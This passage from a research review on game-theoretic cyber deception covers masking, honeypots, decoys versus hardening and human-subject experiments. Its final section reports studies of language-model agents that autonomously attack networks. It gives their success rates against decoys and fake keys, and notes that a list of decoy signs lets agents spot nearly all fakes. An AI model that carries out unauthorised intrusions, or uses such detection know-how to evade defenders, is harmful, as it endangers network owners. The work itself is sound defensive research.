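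An attacker who understands that the defender moved first would instead check whether a sensible leader would choose this division. If the attacker works out the defender's best commitment using the false value of 8, they get 5/9 on A, which matches what they see. The same is true of every deception equilibrium in the model, because the attackers know the defender's payoffs and the defender plans around the attackers' false beliefs. The hyper Nash test is more relevant when the attackers can't see the division, since the defender then gets no benefit from committing first.

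Other hypergame models also treat the defender's behaviour as the clue to the deception. In *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024), the attacker discovers the misperception if the defender does something that would be irrational in the game the attacker sees. *Deceptive Labeling* (2020) requires a stealthy defender to avoid such actions only until the defender can achieve their goal whatever the attacker does, because discovery no longer matters after that.

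None of these tests checks whether the attack itself went as expected. In the third row of the table, the attacker expects to gain 11 and gains nothing, yet the deception counts as stable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that an outrageous lie may arouse suspicion, but they model this only by limiting which lies the defender may tell.

Suppose an intruder thinks there is a 10% chance that an apparent Windows machine is disguised. They try an exploit that works on 80% of real Windows machines and never on a disguised one. If it fails, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a disguise to

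0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36.

A second scan can provide similar evidence, for example if the machine's sequence numbers grow more regularly than those of a real Windows machine. But an intruder who starts by giving deception a probability of zero will keep it at zero, whatever they observe. Cheng and colleagues' attackers are like this, because their model of the game doesn't include the possibility of deception.

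### Attackers who expect deception

In a *signalling game*, the attacker considers deception possible from the start. Chance determines a fact, such as whether a machine is real or a honeypot. The defender knows the fact and sends a message, for instance by making the machine look busy or idle. The attacker sees the message, updates their beliefs and acts.

*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) explains the usual solution, a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given what they know and believe, and the attacker's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The equilibrium is *separating* if the defender's message reveals the hidden fact, and *pooling* if the defender sends the same message either way. The attacker knows the defender's strategy, and so resembles the informed attacker in a masking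 game.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes exposes a false message. In its example, real machines are naturally busy and honeypots are idle, but the defender can simulate activity on a honeypot or reduce it on a real machine. The detector raises an alarm for 90% of false messages and 30% of honest ones. Choosing correctly whether to attack is worth 15 to the attacker if the machine is real and 22 if it is a honeypot, so they should attack only if the probability of a honeypot is below 15/37, or about 41%.

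If the defender makes every machine look busy, the attacker has only the alarm to go on:

| Share of honeypots | Probability of a honeypot without an alarm | Probability of a honeypot after an alarm | Attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 25% | Attack either way |
| 28% | 5.3% | 54% | Withdraw after an alarm |

When few machines are honeypots, the attacker ignores even a fairly reliable alarm. When 28% are honeypots, the attacker takes the alarm seriously, and the defender does better by mixing honest and false messages. In equilibrium, the defender leaves about 47% of honeypots looking idle and makes about 9% of real machines look idle. The attacker trusts the message if there is no alarm, but withdraws from a busy-looking machine 83% of the time if there is one. As a result, the attacker attacks 75% of the real machines and 25% of the honeypots. With a useless detector,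 the attacker would attack everything.

Pawlick and colleagues found that the defender can benefit when the attacker has a better honeypot detector. When 10% of the machines are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector attacks regardless of the evidence, while one with a much better detector acts on the alarms and attacks less often. This helps the defender because an attack on a real machine does much more harm than an attacker avoiding a honeypot. When 40% of the machines were honeypots in the same simulations, the defender did best against the poorest detector. Whether a defender should try to remove a clue therefore depends on the mix of machines and on what the attacker would do without it.

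Zhang and colleagues also consider messages on a continuous scale, where larger lies cost more. The sender wants the receiver to overestimate some quantity. Over the lower part of the scale, the sender exaggerates, but the receiver knows by how much and works out the truth. A costly lie may therefore fool nobody, but the sender has to keep telling it because the receiver expects exaggeration. The sender's reports reach the top of the scale before the true quantity does. Above that point the message can't reveal every value, and the receiver can investigate further.

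### When to use a deception that wears out

If attackers learn from what they see, the defender also has to decide when to deceive them. In *When to Deceive*, Yang and Zhu (2025) assume that each deception technique can be used only once and stops helping when the attacker recognises it. The attacker tries to move through a company's network in five steps, from the web server to a critical asset. The defender can show a misleading banner, plant decoy files or use no deception.

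The attacker can see their own position but not which of these three modes is active. They assign a probability to each mode and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each move. The defender gets a reward at each stage only if the attacker's probability for the true mode is no higher than a set threshold. The defender can also change mode a limited number of times.

Yang and Zhu find the best timing by working backwards from the end of the intrusion. The final payoff ranges from 100 if the attacker is still at the web server to −100 if they have reached the asset. At each earlier stage, the program compares the value of keeping the current mode with the value of switching to the best unused one, taking into account how the attacker's beliefs will change.

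Each strategy was run 200 times on intrusions lasting ten stages. Optimal timing did better than switching at fixed times or regular intervals, and made the attacker 25–50% less likely to reach the asset than never switching did. With one switch available, the best plan was to activate the decoy files at the first or second stage. But one of the fixed schedules it beat used the banner, a weaker technique, at stage three, so that comparison mixes the effects of timing and technique.

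In the model, decoy files can also slow an attacker who recognises them. When both players choose the effort that suits the current mode, the attacker's chance of advancing is 30% without deception, 20% with the banner and 10% with decoy files.

The defender can also benefit from suspicion when there is no deception, because an attacker who wrongly thinks the network contains decoys may waste effort avoiding them. In the simulations, this advantage faded as the attacker learned the truth, and long intrusions were worse for the defender in every case.

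How quickly a deception's effect fades depends on how attackers treat evidence. In *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025), Yang and Zhu measure a technique by its "window of superiority", the time for which the defender keeps an advantage in knowledge. An attacker with confirmation bias gives too little weight to evidence against their first impression, which can keep this window open longer. But the same bias could shorten it if the attacker's first impression is that the network is full of traps.

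## Spending one budget on deception and hardening

Money that an administrator spends on deception can't be spent on hardening, meaning measures such as software patches and spare capacity that make attacks less likely to succeed. The budget game across nine attack classes leaves out this trade-off because lying is free, and the original masking game leaves it out because disguises have their own budget. An administrator therefore can't use either game to decide whether to spend additional money on a disguise or a patch.

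A fair comparison of deception and hardening uses the same budget and the same attacker for both, and sets a price for each. Suppose a network has four machines, each worth 12 to an attacker who makes one attempt. A decoy costs 1, and hardening a machine so that attacks on it fail costs 2. The attacker can't tell which machines are decoys or which are hardened, so they pick one at random.

| Budget | Expected loss with decoys only | Expected loss with hardening only |
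|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |

Decoys are better on a small budget because they are cheap. Hardening is better on a large one because each hardened machine reduces the loss by 3, whereas each new decoy helps less than the one before. If hardening a machine cost 1, it would be the better choice at every budget. The better choice therefore depends on both the prices and the size of the budget, and most published models leave out at least one of these.

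### A false weak spot in denial-of-service defences

Thakoor, Vayanos and colleagues, in *Game Theory for Strategic DDoS Mitigation*, come closest to using a single budget. Their defender is an internet provider that divides its processing capacity among several types of denial-of-service traffic. If the attacker sends *g*ₐ units of type *a* and the defender can handle *f*ₐ units, the attacker gains

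Σₐ *u*ₐ max(*g*ₐ − *f*ₐ, 0),

where *u*ₐ is the value of each unit that gets through. Over several rounds, the attacker predicts the next defence from a weighted average of earlier ones. The defender can exploit this by leaving a gap in one round and closing it in the next.

Their example has three types of traffic and two rounds, and each side has 30 units per round. The attacker spreads traffic evenly in the first round and puts it all into one type in the second. The second row below shows one division of capacity that produces the published result.

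| Defence | Gets through in round 1 | Gets through in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10 in both rounds | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 13, 4 and 13, then 0, 30 and 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The defender would need 90 units of capacity to block any attack of this size openly. With deception, 30 are enough in the second round because the defender knows where the attack will come. The deception requires no separate spending, but it lets 6 units through in the first round.

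It also leaves two types of traffic undefended in the second round. An attacker who expects the switch would send 30 units of one of those types, for a total of 36. If the attacker takes the bait with probability *q*, the average total is 6 + 30(1 − *q*), which is below 20 only if *q* exceeds 8/15, or about 53%.

The example also gives the attacker a poor opening move. Spreading traffic evenly achieves nothing against an even defence, whereas putting all 30 units into one randomly chosen type would get 20 through on average. With that opening, the totals would be 40 without deception and 20 with it, so deception would halve the damage instead of reducing it by 70%.

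### Decoys on top of other defences

In *Optimal Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense with Deception in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Ma, Han and colleagues let the defender place fake targets and make certain attack steps more costly. An attack graph is a map of the steps an intruder can take towards a target. In one test, the intruder moves across a six-by-six grid towards real targets while avoiding sensors. The table shows the intruder's chance of reaching a real target.

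| Location of the decoys | No reward on the decoys | Decoys only | Decoys and costlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair of cells | 99% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Second pair of cells | 99% | 4.0% | 0.3% |

Making steps harder for the intruder helped much more with the second pair of decoys than with the first, although the defender could alter the same steps in both cases. Moving the decoys also helped more than making steps harder with the first pair in place. But each kind of defence had its own budget, and Ma and colleagues never tested harder steps alone, so the table can't show which defence achieved more for its budget. Their scoring also understates the value of hardening, because the defender scores only when the intruder reaches a decoy, and not when the intruder gives up because the attack has become too hard.

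Ma and colleagues also found that the defence depends on the type of attacker. In a smaller attack graph, decoys designed for an attacker who always makes the best choice scored 0.654 against that attacker but only 0.444 against one who makes mistakes. Decoys designed for the error-prone attacker scored about 0.65 against both. Ma and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Milani and colleagues that allocates deceptive and protective resources together.

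Wan, Cho and colleagues, in *Foureye*, simulated a network of 500 machines whose defender can use up to eight defences:

| Conventional defence | Cost | Deceptive defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating firewalls | 1 | False vulnerability information | 1 |
| Patching software | 2 | Fake encryption keys | 2 |
| Replacing encryption keys | 3 | Hiding network connections | 2 |
| Evicting compromised machines | 3 | Honeypots | 3 |

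The study compared a defender who had all eight defences with one who had only the four conventional ones. Both chose one defence at a time, with no limit on total spending. The network survived longest when deception was available and the players were uncertain about each other's moves. That setting also had the highest average defence cost and the lowest utility for the defender. Whether deception looks worthwhile therefore depends on whether an administrator judges it by the time until the network fails or by the model's own utility.

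The longer survival may not be due to deception alone. With deception, the defender let low-risk intruders stay so that it could study them, which by assumption improved the simulated intrusion detector. Without deception, the defender immediately evicted every machine that the detector flagged, including false alarms. Evicting half of the machines was one of the conditions for failure, so this policy alone could make the network fail sooner. A fairer test would also let the defender without deception delay evictions.

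### Decoys against a transparent baseline

*Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* (Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen, 2026) compares two versions of a game with the same targets, payoffs and type of attacker. In the transparent version, the defender spreads a fixed number of security resources over real targets. In the other, the defender can also buy decoys at a fixed price.

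The defender should buy no decoys if each costs more than the largest gain any one of them could bring. If each decoy helps no more than the one before, the defender should keep buying until the next gain would be smaller than the price. Decoys are worthless against an attacker who never attacks one.

However, the defence with decoys is compared with a transparent defence that does not get the same money for hardening, so a poor purchase can look good. In the four-machine example, suppose losses and prices are in the same unit. The first three decoys reduce the loss by 2.4, 1.6 and 1.14, each more than the price of 1, while the fourth would reduce it by only 0.86. The rule therefore recommends three decoys, for a total cost of 9.86 including the remaining loss. This is better than the loss of 12 with no defence, but hardening all four machines would cost 8 and leave no loss.

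Shahin and colleagues measure the value of deception as the defender's utility with decoys divided by the utility without them. They restrict this ratio to games where the defender's utility without decoys is positive, which excludes many security problems because an attack usually leaves the defender with a loss. If decoys halved a loss from 12 to 6, the ratio would be 0.5, wrongly suggesting that they had made things worse. They also report the difference between the two utilities, which works for losses too.

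### When openness deters an attack

All the comparisons so far assume that the attacker will attack something. An administrator may prefer to deter the attack altogether, which requires the attacker to know about the defence.

In one extension of their model, Shahin and colleagues consider an attacker who knows how many decoys there are and examines a target with an imperfect detector. Let *R* be the attacker's gain from a real target and *C* the loss from a decoy. Attacking is worthwhile only if the probability that the target is real is at least τ = *C*/(*R* + *C*). With *N* real targets, the number of decoys *n* needed to deter an attack when the detector raises no alarm is given by

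*n* > *N*(1 − β)(1 − τ) / [τ(1 − α)],

where β is the chance of an alarm on a real target and α the chance of an alarm on a decoy.

Suppose there are ten real targets and the gain and loss are equal, so τ is ½. If the detector raises an alarm on 10% of both real targets and decoys, the defender needs more than ten decoys. If it raises an alarm on 40% of decoys and still 10% of real targets, the defender needs more than 15. Decoys can only discourage intruders who know that there might be some, although a secret decoy might still catch an intruder.

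Deception can also undo the deterrent effect of ordinary defences. In the two-class budget game, an uncovered attack is worth 10 on A and 5 on B. The attacker expects to gain 3.33 under the best open division, 4.44 if the defender makes B seem worth 8, and 1.67 if the defender makes B seem worth 2. Now suppose that the attacker also has to pay to mount an attack, and stays away if the expected gain is smaller than this cost. The defender's losses are:

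| Cost of mounting an attack | Truth | B seems worth 8 | B seems worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.78 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.78 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an attack costs 4, the open defence deters the attacker, but exaggerating B's value provokes an attack. Both sides lose from that attack, which gains the attacker only 2.78. Openness is better than exaggeration whenever an attack costs between 3.33 and 4.44. Understating B's value doesn't have this drawback, because it lowers the gain the attacker expects.

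An administrator whose defences are already strong enough to discourage most intruders should therefore be wary of using bait. Bait is more useful against intruders who will attack anyway, such as the one in the denial-of-service game.

### Why results for decoys may not apply to masks

*Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) combines decoys in a computer network with physical ones, such as fake unmanned vehicles. Copying each component in both places makes it harder for an attacker to expose a fake by comparing the two. The defender chooses how often to imitate each of eight real vulnerabilities. Decoys in both places worked better than decoys in only one. Sayed and colleagues also calculated the benefit of fixing each vulnerability but did not include the cost of the fix.

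None of these five models changes the fingerprint of a real machine:

| Model | Form of deception | What it is compared with | One shared budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakoor and colleagues | A false gap in capacity | An even division of the same capacity | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues | Fake targets | Fake targets plus costlier attack steps | No |
| Wan and colleagues | Honeypots, fake keys, hidden connections and false vulnerability information | Conventional defences only | No |
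| Shahin and colleagues | Decoys | The same game without decoys | No |
| Sayed and colleagues | Digital and physical decoys | Simpler ways of placing decoys | No |

The false vulnerability information in Foureye is the closest to masking, because it makes weak machines look strong and vice versa. The published comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the honeypots and other deceptions.

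A decoy gives the attacker another target and can alert the defender when someone touches it. A mask does neither, so it may be worth much less on the same network. In the four-machine example, two decoys reduce the loss from 12 to 8, but giving all four machines the same fingerprint doesn't reduce it, because the machines are equally valuable.

Masking helps when machines differ in value, but hardening may be a better choice in that case. Suppose one machine is worth 48 and the other three are worth nothing. Giving all four the same fingerprint would reduce an informed attacker's expected gain from 48 to 12, while hardening the valuable machine would reduce it to zero and use 2 units of the budget. Masking is easier to justify if the administrator can't harden that machine, for instance because nobody has released a patch yet.

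Masking a machine can disrupt its users' work. A decoy has no ordinary users, but the administrator has to build it and keep it convincing.

### Where the payoffs come from

The numbers in such games are often invented. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers to find out why practitioners rarely use these models. They describe the payoffs in games about intrusion detection as "unitless and arbitrary", and cite one game that assumes, with little justification, that a false alarm is 20% as bad as a breach. A defender could measure their own costs, but an attacker's gains are much harder to measure. Few models allow for uncertainty about who the attacker is, what they can do or what they want.

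This criticism is less serious when a model only ranks maskings of equal cost. Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same positive number doesn't change anyone's best choice, so the ranking doesn't require a real unit. But to decide whether a masking is worth its price, the administrator has to express the price and the avoided loss in the same unit. Comparisons between deception and hardening therefore depend especially on realistic payoffs.

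Collins and colleagues recommend basing payoffs on public standards such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Sayed and colleagues did this with two versions of CVSS, so their results show how much the choice of version matters. The table gives the defender's utility, where closer to zero is better. Ripple20, Log4Shell and Heartbleed are three of the eight vulnerabilities.

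| Defence | CVSS version 2 | CVSS version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys placed at random | −60.25 | −87.00 |
| Decoys placed by a greedy rule | −58.00 | −102.00 |
| Best mix of decoys | −52.10 | −48.94 |
| Best mix, with Ripple20 fixed | −46.40 | −26.59 |
| Best mix, with Log4Shell fixed | −47.04 | −26.49 |
| Best mix, with Heartbleed fixed | −53.80 | −28.49 |

The best mix of decoys necessarily beats the two simpler methods under both versions, because Sayed and colleagues chose it to maximise this utility. The other results are less stable. The greedy rule beats random placement under version 2 but loses to it under version 3. Ripple20 and Log4Shell are almost equally worth fixing under either version, but fixing Heartbleed reduces the loss by more than 40% under version 3 and slightly increases it under version 2. A fix can hurt the defender in this game because the attacker may switch to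 a flaw that does more damage.

The exploit probabilities Sayed and colleagues use also don't match their stated method. For CVSS version 3, they say they multiply four ratings to get the probability of a successful exploit. That product can't exceed about 0.47, but they use larger probabilities for six of the eight vulnerabilities, up to 0.727. Public scores make payoffs easier to check but don't guarantee that the payoffs are right.

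### Payoffs in dollars

Hossain and Calboreanu go further and express the defender's payoffs in dollars. Their model concerns when to isolate a network that may be under attack, and involves no deception. They based it on the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts:

1. They divided a CVSS exploitability score of 2.87 by the highest possible score, 3.887, and treated the result, 0.739, as the attacker's probability of success.
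2. They simulated financial losses 10,000 times with a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which gave an average of $92.58 million.
3. They set the cost of isolating the network at $15 million.

The defender should isolate the network when the probability of an attack in progress exceeds

15 / (0.739 × 92.58) = 0.219, or about 22%.

In their example, one alert raises this probability from 2% to 38%, which is enough to justify isolation.

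Each input is open to question. A CVSS score measures how easy a flaw is to exploit, and dividing it by its maximum doesn't show how often attacks succeed. The $15 million is an estimate of the ransom that another company, Caesars Entertainment, paid after a similar attack, not the measured cost of isolating a network.

The loss figure also seems to count the attacker's chance of success twice. Hossain and Calboreanu already scale the simulated annual losses by that chance, and the formula then multiplies by it again. The ranges they give for direct and indirect losses imply an average of about $113.5 million per successful breach. With that figure, the threshold falls from 22% to about 18%.

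The decision is much more sensitive to the cost of isolation. According to Hossain and Calboreanu, the threshold is 7.3% if isolation costs $5 million and 51.1% if it costs $35 million. With their other figures unchanged, the alert that justifies isolation at $15 million would no longer justify it above about $26 million.

An administrator can use a break-even figure like this without knowing the exact cost, as long as they can tell whether the cost is above or below it. The same approach works for deception. In the denial-of-service example, the administrator needs only good reason to believe that the probability of the attacker taking the bait is well above 53%.

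## Tests on people and on automated attackers

The results so far on how attackers respond to masking come from proofs and simulations, in which the attacker behaves as the model assumes. In *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception Using CyberVAN* (2020), Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues had people play the attacker. They describe their experiment as the first formal study of whether masking works against human attackers. It tested a version of Schlenker and colleagues' optimal masking, and some of the same researchers worked on both.

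### Thirty people and a masked network

The 30 participants came from email groups of cybersecurity researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and had to pass a test of basic security knowledge. About 57% had or were studying for a degree in cybersecurity, and 20% had no practical experience. Half faced optimised masking and the rest faced disguises assigned at random.

Each participant played five rounds after a practice round, and each round had a different network of 12 virtual machines. Honeyd, a program that imitates other systems, faked the operating systems and open ports that Nmap scans reported. After scanning, participants picked a machine and an exploit. If the exploit matched the machine's true configuration, they earned 2 to 15 points, depending on the configuration, and otherwise they earned nothing. Ten points were worth a dollar.

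The researchers also gave participants the matrix φ for each round, which made them informed attackers. In one example, five machines appeared to run FreeBSD, but three were Avaya devices worth 6 points each and two were Ubuntu machines worth 5 each. The Avaya exploit had a 3/5 chance of working on a machine picked at random from this group, so it was worth 3.6 points on average, while the Ubuntu exploit was worth 2. The optimised masking minimised the highest such average across the network.

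This masking did not do significantly better than random masking. Participants who faced it chose a working exploit more often (p = 0.10) but earned fewer points (p = 0.43), and both differences could easily be due to chance. With 15 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, so it doesn't show that the two maskings are equally good. The study also had no undisguised network for comparison, so it can't show how much either masking helped.

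In every round but the fourth, participants earned less than a perfectly rational attacker would have. Many preferred a likely success to a larger expected gain. In the first round under the optimised masking, most attacked a machine running Slackware, an old version of Linux. They were certain to break into it, but it was worth only 2 points, and no other target had a lower expected payoff. Participants said afterwards that they had calculated the probabilities, so they probably chose the safe option knowingly. Aggarwal and colleagues call this a certainty bias.

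This bias may explain why participants succeeded more often against the optimised masking but earned less. The algorithm minimises the attacker's best expected payoff, and hiding a machine worth 2 points does little to lower it, so the masking can leave cautious attackers an easy, low-value target. However, 2 points were worth only 20 cents, and criminals may treat risk differently when they stand to gain or lose much more. The participants also had no tools for checking whether Nmap's results were true.

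In *Designing effective masking strategies for cyberdefense through human experimentation and cognitive models* (Aggarwal, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022), the group later combined experiments on people with models of how they make decisions. In *Human-Subject Experiments on Risk-Based Cyber Camouflage Games* (Aggarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2023), it tested a defence designed for risk-averse attackers on people in the same testbed, CyberVAN, and reported that it was effective.

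### A masking game in which attacks can fail

That defence comes from Thakoor and colleagues' risk-based camouflage game. In the earlier camouflage games, an attack always yields the machine's value. In this one, the attacker chooses an observed configuration *j* and an exploit for one true configuration *i*. The exploit works only if the machine really has configuration *i*, so the attacker's expected gain is

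(φᵢⱼ/*m*ⱼ) · *v*ᵢ,

where, as before, φᵢⱼ of the *m*ⱼ machines that appear as *j* have true configuration *i*, and *v*ᵢ is their value to the attacker. The defender's expected loss has the same form but uses the defender's own values.

Masking can be much more useful under these rules. Suppose four machines, each worth 8, have different true configurations. In the original game, giving them the same disguise doesn't help, because the attacker gains 8 from any of them. In the risk-based game, each exploit works on only one of the four, so the attacker's expected gain falls to 2.

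Finding the best masking is still NP-hard with feasibility limits and a budget, even in a zero-sum game. Without those restrictions, the defender never needs more than one disguise in a zero-sum game or two in a general-sum game. Thakoor and colleagues use the two-disguise limit to build an algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of machines. This shortcut is not available in the earlier general-sum game, where the attacker's gain depends on every kind of machine behind a disguise. In Thakoor and colleagues' game, the gain depends only on how many machines the exploit works on and how many share the disguise.

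### Planning for attackers who avoid risk

To represent caution, Thakoor and colleagues use *prospect theory*, a psychological model of how people choose between risky options. The attacker perceives a value *v* as

*R*(*v*) = *c*(*v*/*c*)^λ,

where *c* is the highest value on the network. If λ is 1, the attacker sees the true values. If λ is below 1, less valuable machines seem closer in value to the best one than they really are. The attacker then chooses the attack with the highest *prospect*, which is the perceived value multiplied by the probability of success.

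For example, suppose an attacker can choose between 2 points for certain and a one-in-three chance of 15. A rational attacker takes the gamble, which is worth 5 points on average. If λ is 0.5, the attacker perceives the certain 2 points as about 5.5 and takes them instead. The attacker makes this choice whenever λ is below about 0.55.

Full prospect theory also covers how people distort probabilities, but Thakoor and colleagues leave this out because it would make the best masking too hard to compute. The omission could matter, because the participants in CyberVAN may have given extra weight to certainty. Their choice of the Slackware machine fits either explanation.

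The defender assumes the probability of each attack is proportional to the exponential of its prospect, then estimates λ by finding the value that makes the attacker's past choices most likely. The method could use data from an experiment like the one in CyberVAN, but the published gains come from the simulations mentioned earlier, in which the researchers drew each attacker's λ from a known distribution. The table compares the fitted defence with one that assumes perfect rationality, on networks with 15 machines and five true configurations.

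| Average λ | Change in loss, similar attackers | Change in loss, moderately varied attackers | Change in loss, highly varied attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (very cautious) | −20% | −17% | −12% |
| 0.50 | −14% | −6% | −3% |
| 0.71 (slightly cautious) | −12% | −6% | +7% |

These results favour the fitted defence because the simulated attackers followed the same formula the defender was fitting. When the simulated attackers distorted values in a different way, the fitted defence did much worse than the one designed for rational attackers.

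They also propose a method that needs neither data nor a model of behaviour. It looks for a masking under which every mistake by the attacker helps the defender. If the attacker picks a target that yields less than the best one, the defender's loss must fall by at least a set fraction of the attacker's shortfall. They tested this on *quantal response* attackers, who choose better targets more often but not always. The method reduced the average loss by about 10% against attackers who chose almost at random, and increased it by about 10% against nearly rational ones.

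### People who did not know about the deception

In *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors*, Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) tested people who, unlike the participants in CyberVAN, did not know how the defender had disguised the network. In 18 sessions, a participant tried to steal a secret string, called a flag, from up to three vulnerable programs. Each program had no defence, a filter called Snort that looks for known attacks, or a *honey-patch*. A honey-patch fixes the flaw but sends anyone who tries to exploit it to a decoy, where the attack appears to work and yields a fake flag.

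| Defence | Attempts | Real flag stolen | Fake flag stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 13 | – |
| Snort | 16 | 11 | – |
| Honey-patch | 18 | 0 | 12 |

No participant realised that a flag was fake until the researchers told them. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that this kind of deception outperforms patching, but none of their participants faced an ordinary patch, which would also have protected the real flags. The effect specific to deception was that, in 12 of 18 attempts, attackers wrongly believed they had succeeded.

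The researchers also compared the results with a game in which the attacker tries one program after another. An expert had guessed that attackers would steal the real flag 75% of the time without a honey-patch and 40% of the time with one. The first guess was close to the overall rate of 73%, but the rate varied widely between programs. Without a honey-patch, everyone broke into the easiest program, while 55% and 60% broke into the other two. The second guess was far too high, since nobody stole a real flag from a honey-patched program.

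When Bhambri and colleagues replaced the expert's guesses with figures from the experiment, the defender's expected payoff fell slightly. The advice hardly changed, and the recommended probability of honey-patching the first program rose from 0.46 to 0.50. The size of the change in payoff is uncertain because the updated game uses success rates of 43% and 40% for the two harder programs, which are lower than the published counts imply.

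A disguise can also exploit what psychologists call representativeness, people's habit of judging something by how closely it resembles a familiar type. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) reports on two hacking challenges designed around this habit. One significantly diverted attackers to routes with no vulnerability.

The Tularosa study examined how a warning about possible deception affected 130 professional red-teamers, who attack organisations' systems with permission to test them. Some faced a network with decoys and others did not, and the researchers warned some in each group. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) report in *Rouxii* that warned participants made less progress and spent more effort, even though they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

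This is consistent with the finding that an informed attacker does at least as well as an uninformed one in a zero-sum masking game. The informed attacker in that game knows the whole scheme and can calculate the best response, while the red-teamers knew only that something might be false. A vague warning can make attackers doubt genuine information without helping them identify what is fake.

### Language-model agents with and without deception

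Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on agents that use large language models to choose and run attack tools without human help. The tests covered below use decoys, false credentials or copies of a service. None of them changes the fingerprint of a real machine's TCP/IP stack, so they provide only indirect evidence about masking.

*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) found that attacking agents in emulated networks could waste 88–92% of their commands on decoy machines. But the effect of a defence depended heavily on the attacker's strategy. One layered defence delayed attackers by anywhere from 3% to 49%.

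Three studies from late 2026 measured how often agents broke into the real target. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, planted decoys in web applications and redirected any client that interacted with one to an isolated copy of the application. *AgentTrap* (2026) placed fake web addresses beside the vulnerable one and adapted their responses to the agent's behaviour. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, replaced a leaked access key with a fake one and cut off any client that used it.

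| Defence | Attacker | Successful without the defence | Successful with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys and an isolated copy | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Decoys and an isolated copy | ARTEX, same tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Decoys and an isolated copy | ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake addresses beside the real one | Eight different agents | 95.8% | 79.2% |
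| Fake key in place of a real one | A small open model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

ARTEX is an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies were already using by late August 2026. With the defence in place, nine of its 40 runs on the first set of tasks were invalid, so the result of zero comes from the other 31. The result for Claude Opus 4.8 is a less reliable guide to other settings because Roh and colleagues designed the decoys after observing that model on the same tasks.

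In *AgentTrap*, agents could still reach the real vulnerability, which probably explains much of its weaker result. In Roh and colleagues' defence, an agent that had taken the bait could no longer reach the real application. ARTEX's exploit worked on the isolated copy in about half of the runs with deception, so the defence often redirected a successful attack instead of preventing the agent from finding one. *AgentSnare* (2026) takes a third approach, adding new decoys along the path the agent explores. Roh and colleagues note that in its tests, agents with three attempts at each of 15 tasks never exploited the real target.

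Ghifiardi also tested hardening alone, a comparison missing from most studies of deception. Removing the leaked key reduced the agent's success from 20 out of 20 to zero, as did replacing it with a fake. The fake key had the added benefit of detecting the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The target was a single mock application, and the task instructions specified where the agent should look.

In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the real key in place and put decoys elsewhere in the application. A somewhat larger model ignored the decoys, found the key and took the protected records in six requests. A mask may be harder to ignore than a decoy, because any attacker who scans the machine sees it. The agent could still skip the scan and try its exploit on every machine.

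Deception can also catch legitimate agents. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent with permission to use the application already had the correct key but chose the fake one, and the defence cut it off.

### Do agents notice?

Cordeiro and colleagues tested how well agents recognise decoys. They ran three open models on 11 arrangements of real and fake services. One version of their agent saw only the results of its scans. The other also received a list of known signs of a decoy and a rule for interpreting them.

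| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Fake services recognised | 19% | 97% |
| Fake SSH log-in services recognised | 68% | 98% |
| Real SSH services wrongly called fake | 4.9% | 0.7% |

The warning signs appeared about equally often in both versions' scan results, but without the list the agents usually didn't recognise what the signs meant. The agents did much better with SSH, a common way to log in remotely, than with the fake industrial equipment in the same test. The 97% figure shows that agents can apply a known list of signs. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle disguises whose flaws nobody has published, or how they would do with only a general warning.

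Cordeiro and colleagues tested such a warning separately by asking the agents for their next step before and after telling them that the network contained decoys. Agents without the list abandoned 23% of their planned attacks, compared with 40% for agents with the list.

Suspicion doesn't always protect an agent. Roh and colleagues told every agent to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and to check them, but one agent, ARTEX, still reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with deception. In five of those 30 cases, its report correctly labelled something else as a decoy.

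The evidence that deception delays attackers is weaker. In Cordeiro and colleagues' tests, an older agent called PentestGPT didn't reach a proper verdict on 62% of the fake services, often because it kept probing services that accepted its connection but never answered. It took about 150 minutes per network in the slowest case, compared with about five for the researchers' own agent. But the two agents use different tools and methods, so this gap doesn't measure the delay caused by deception.

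### Is an agent naive or informed?

Like the naive attacker, an agent without special instructions usually takes a service to be what it appears to be. But a defender can't count on this, because a few paragraphs of added instructions were enough to change it. Even with those instructions, the agent is not an informed attacker in the masking game's sense, because it knows how disguises tend to fail but not how this administrator has assigned them.

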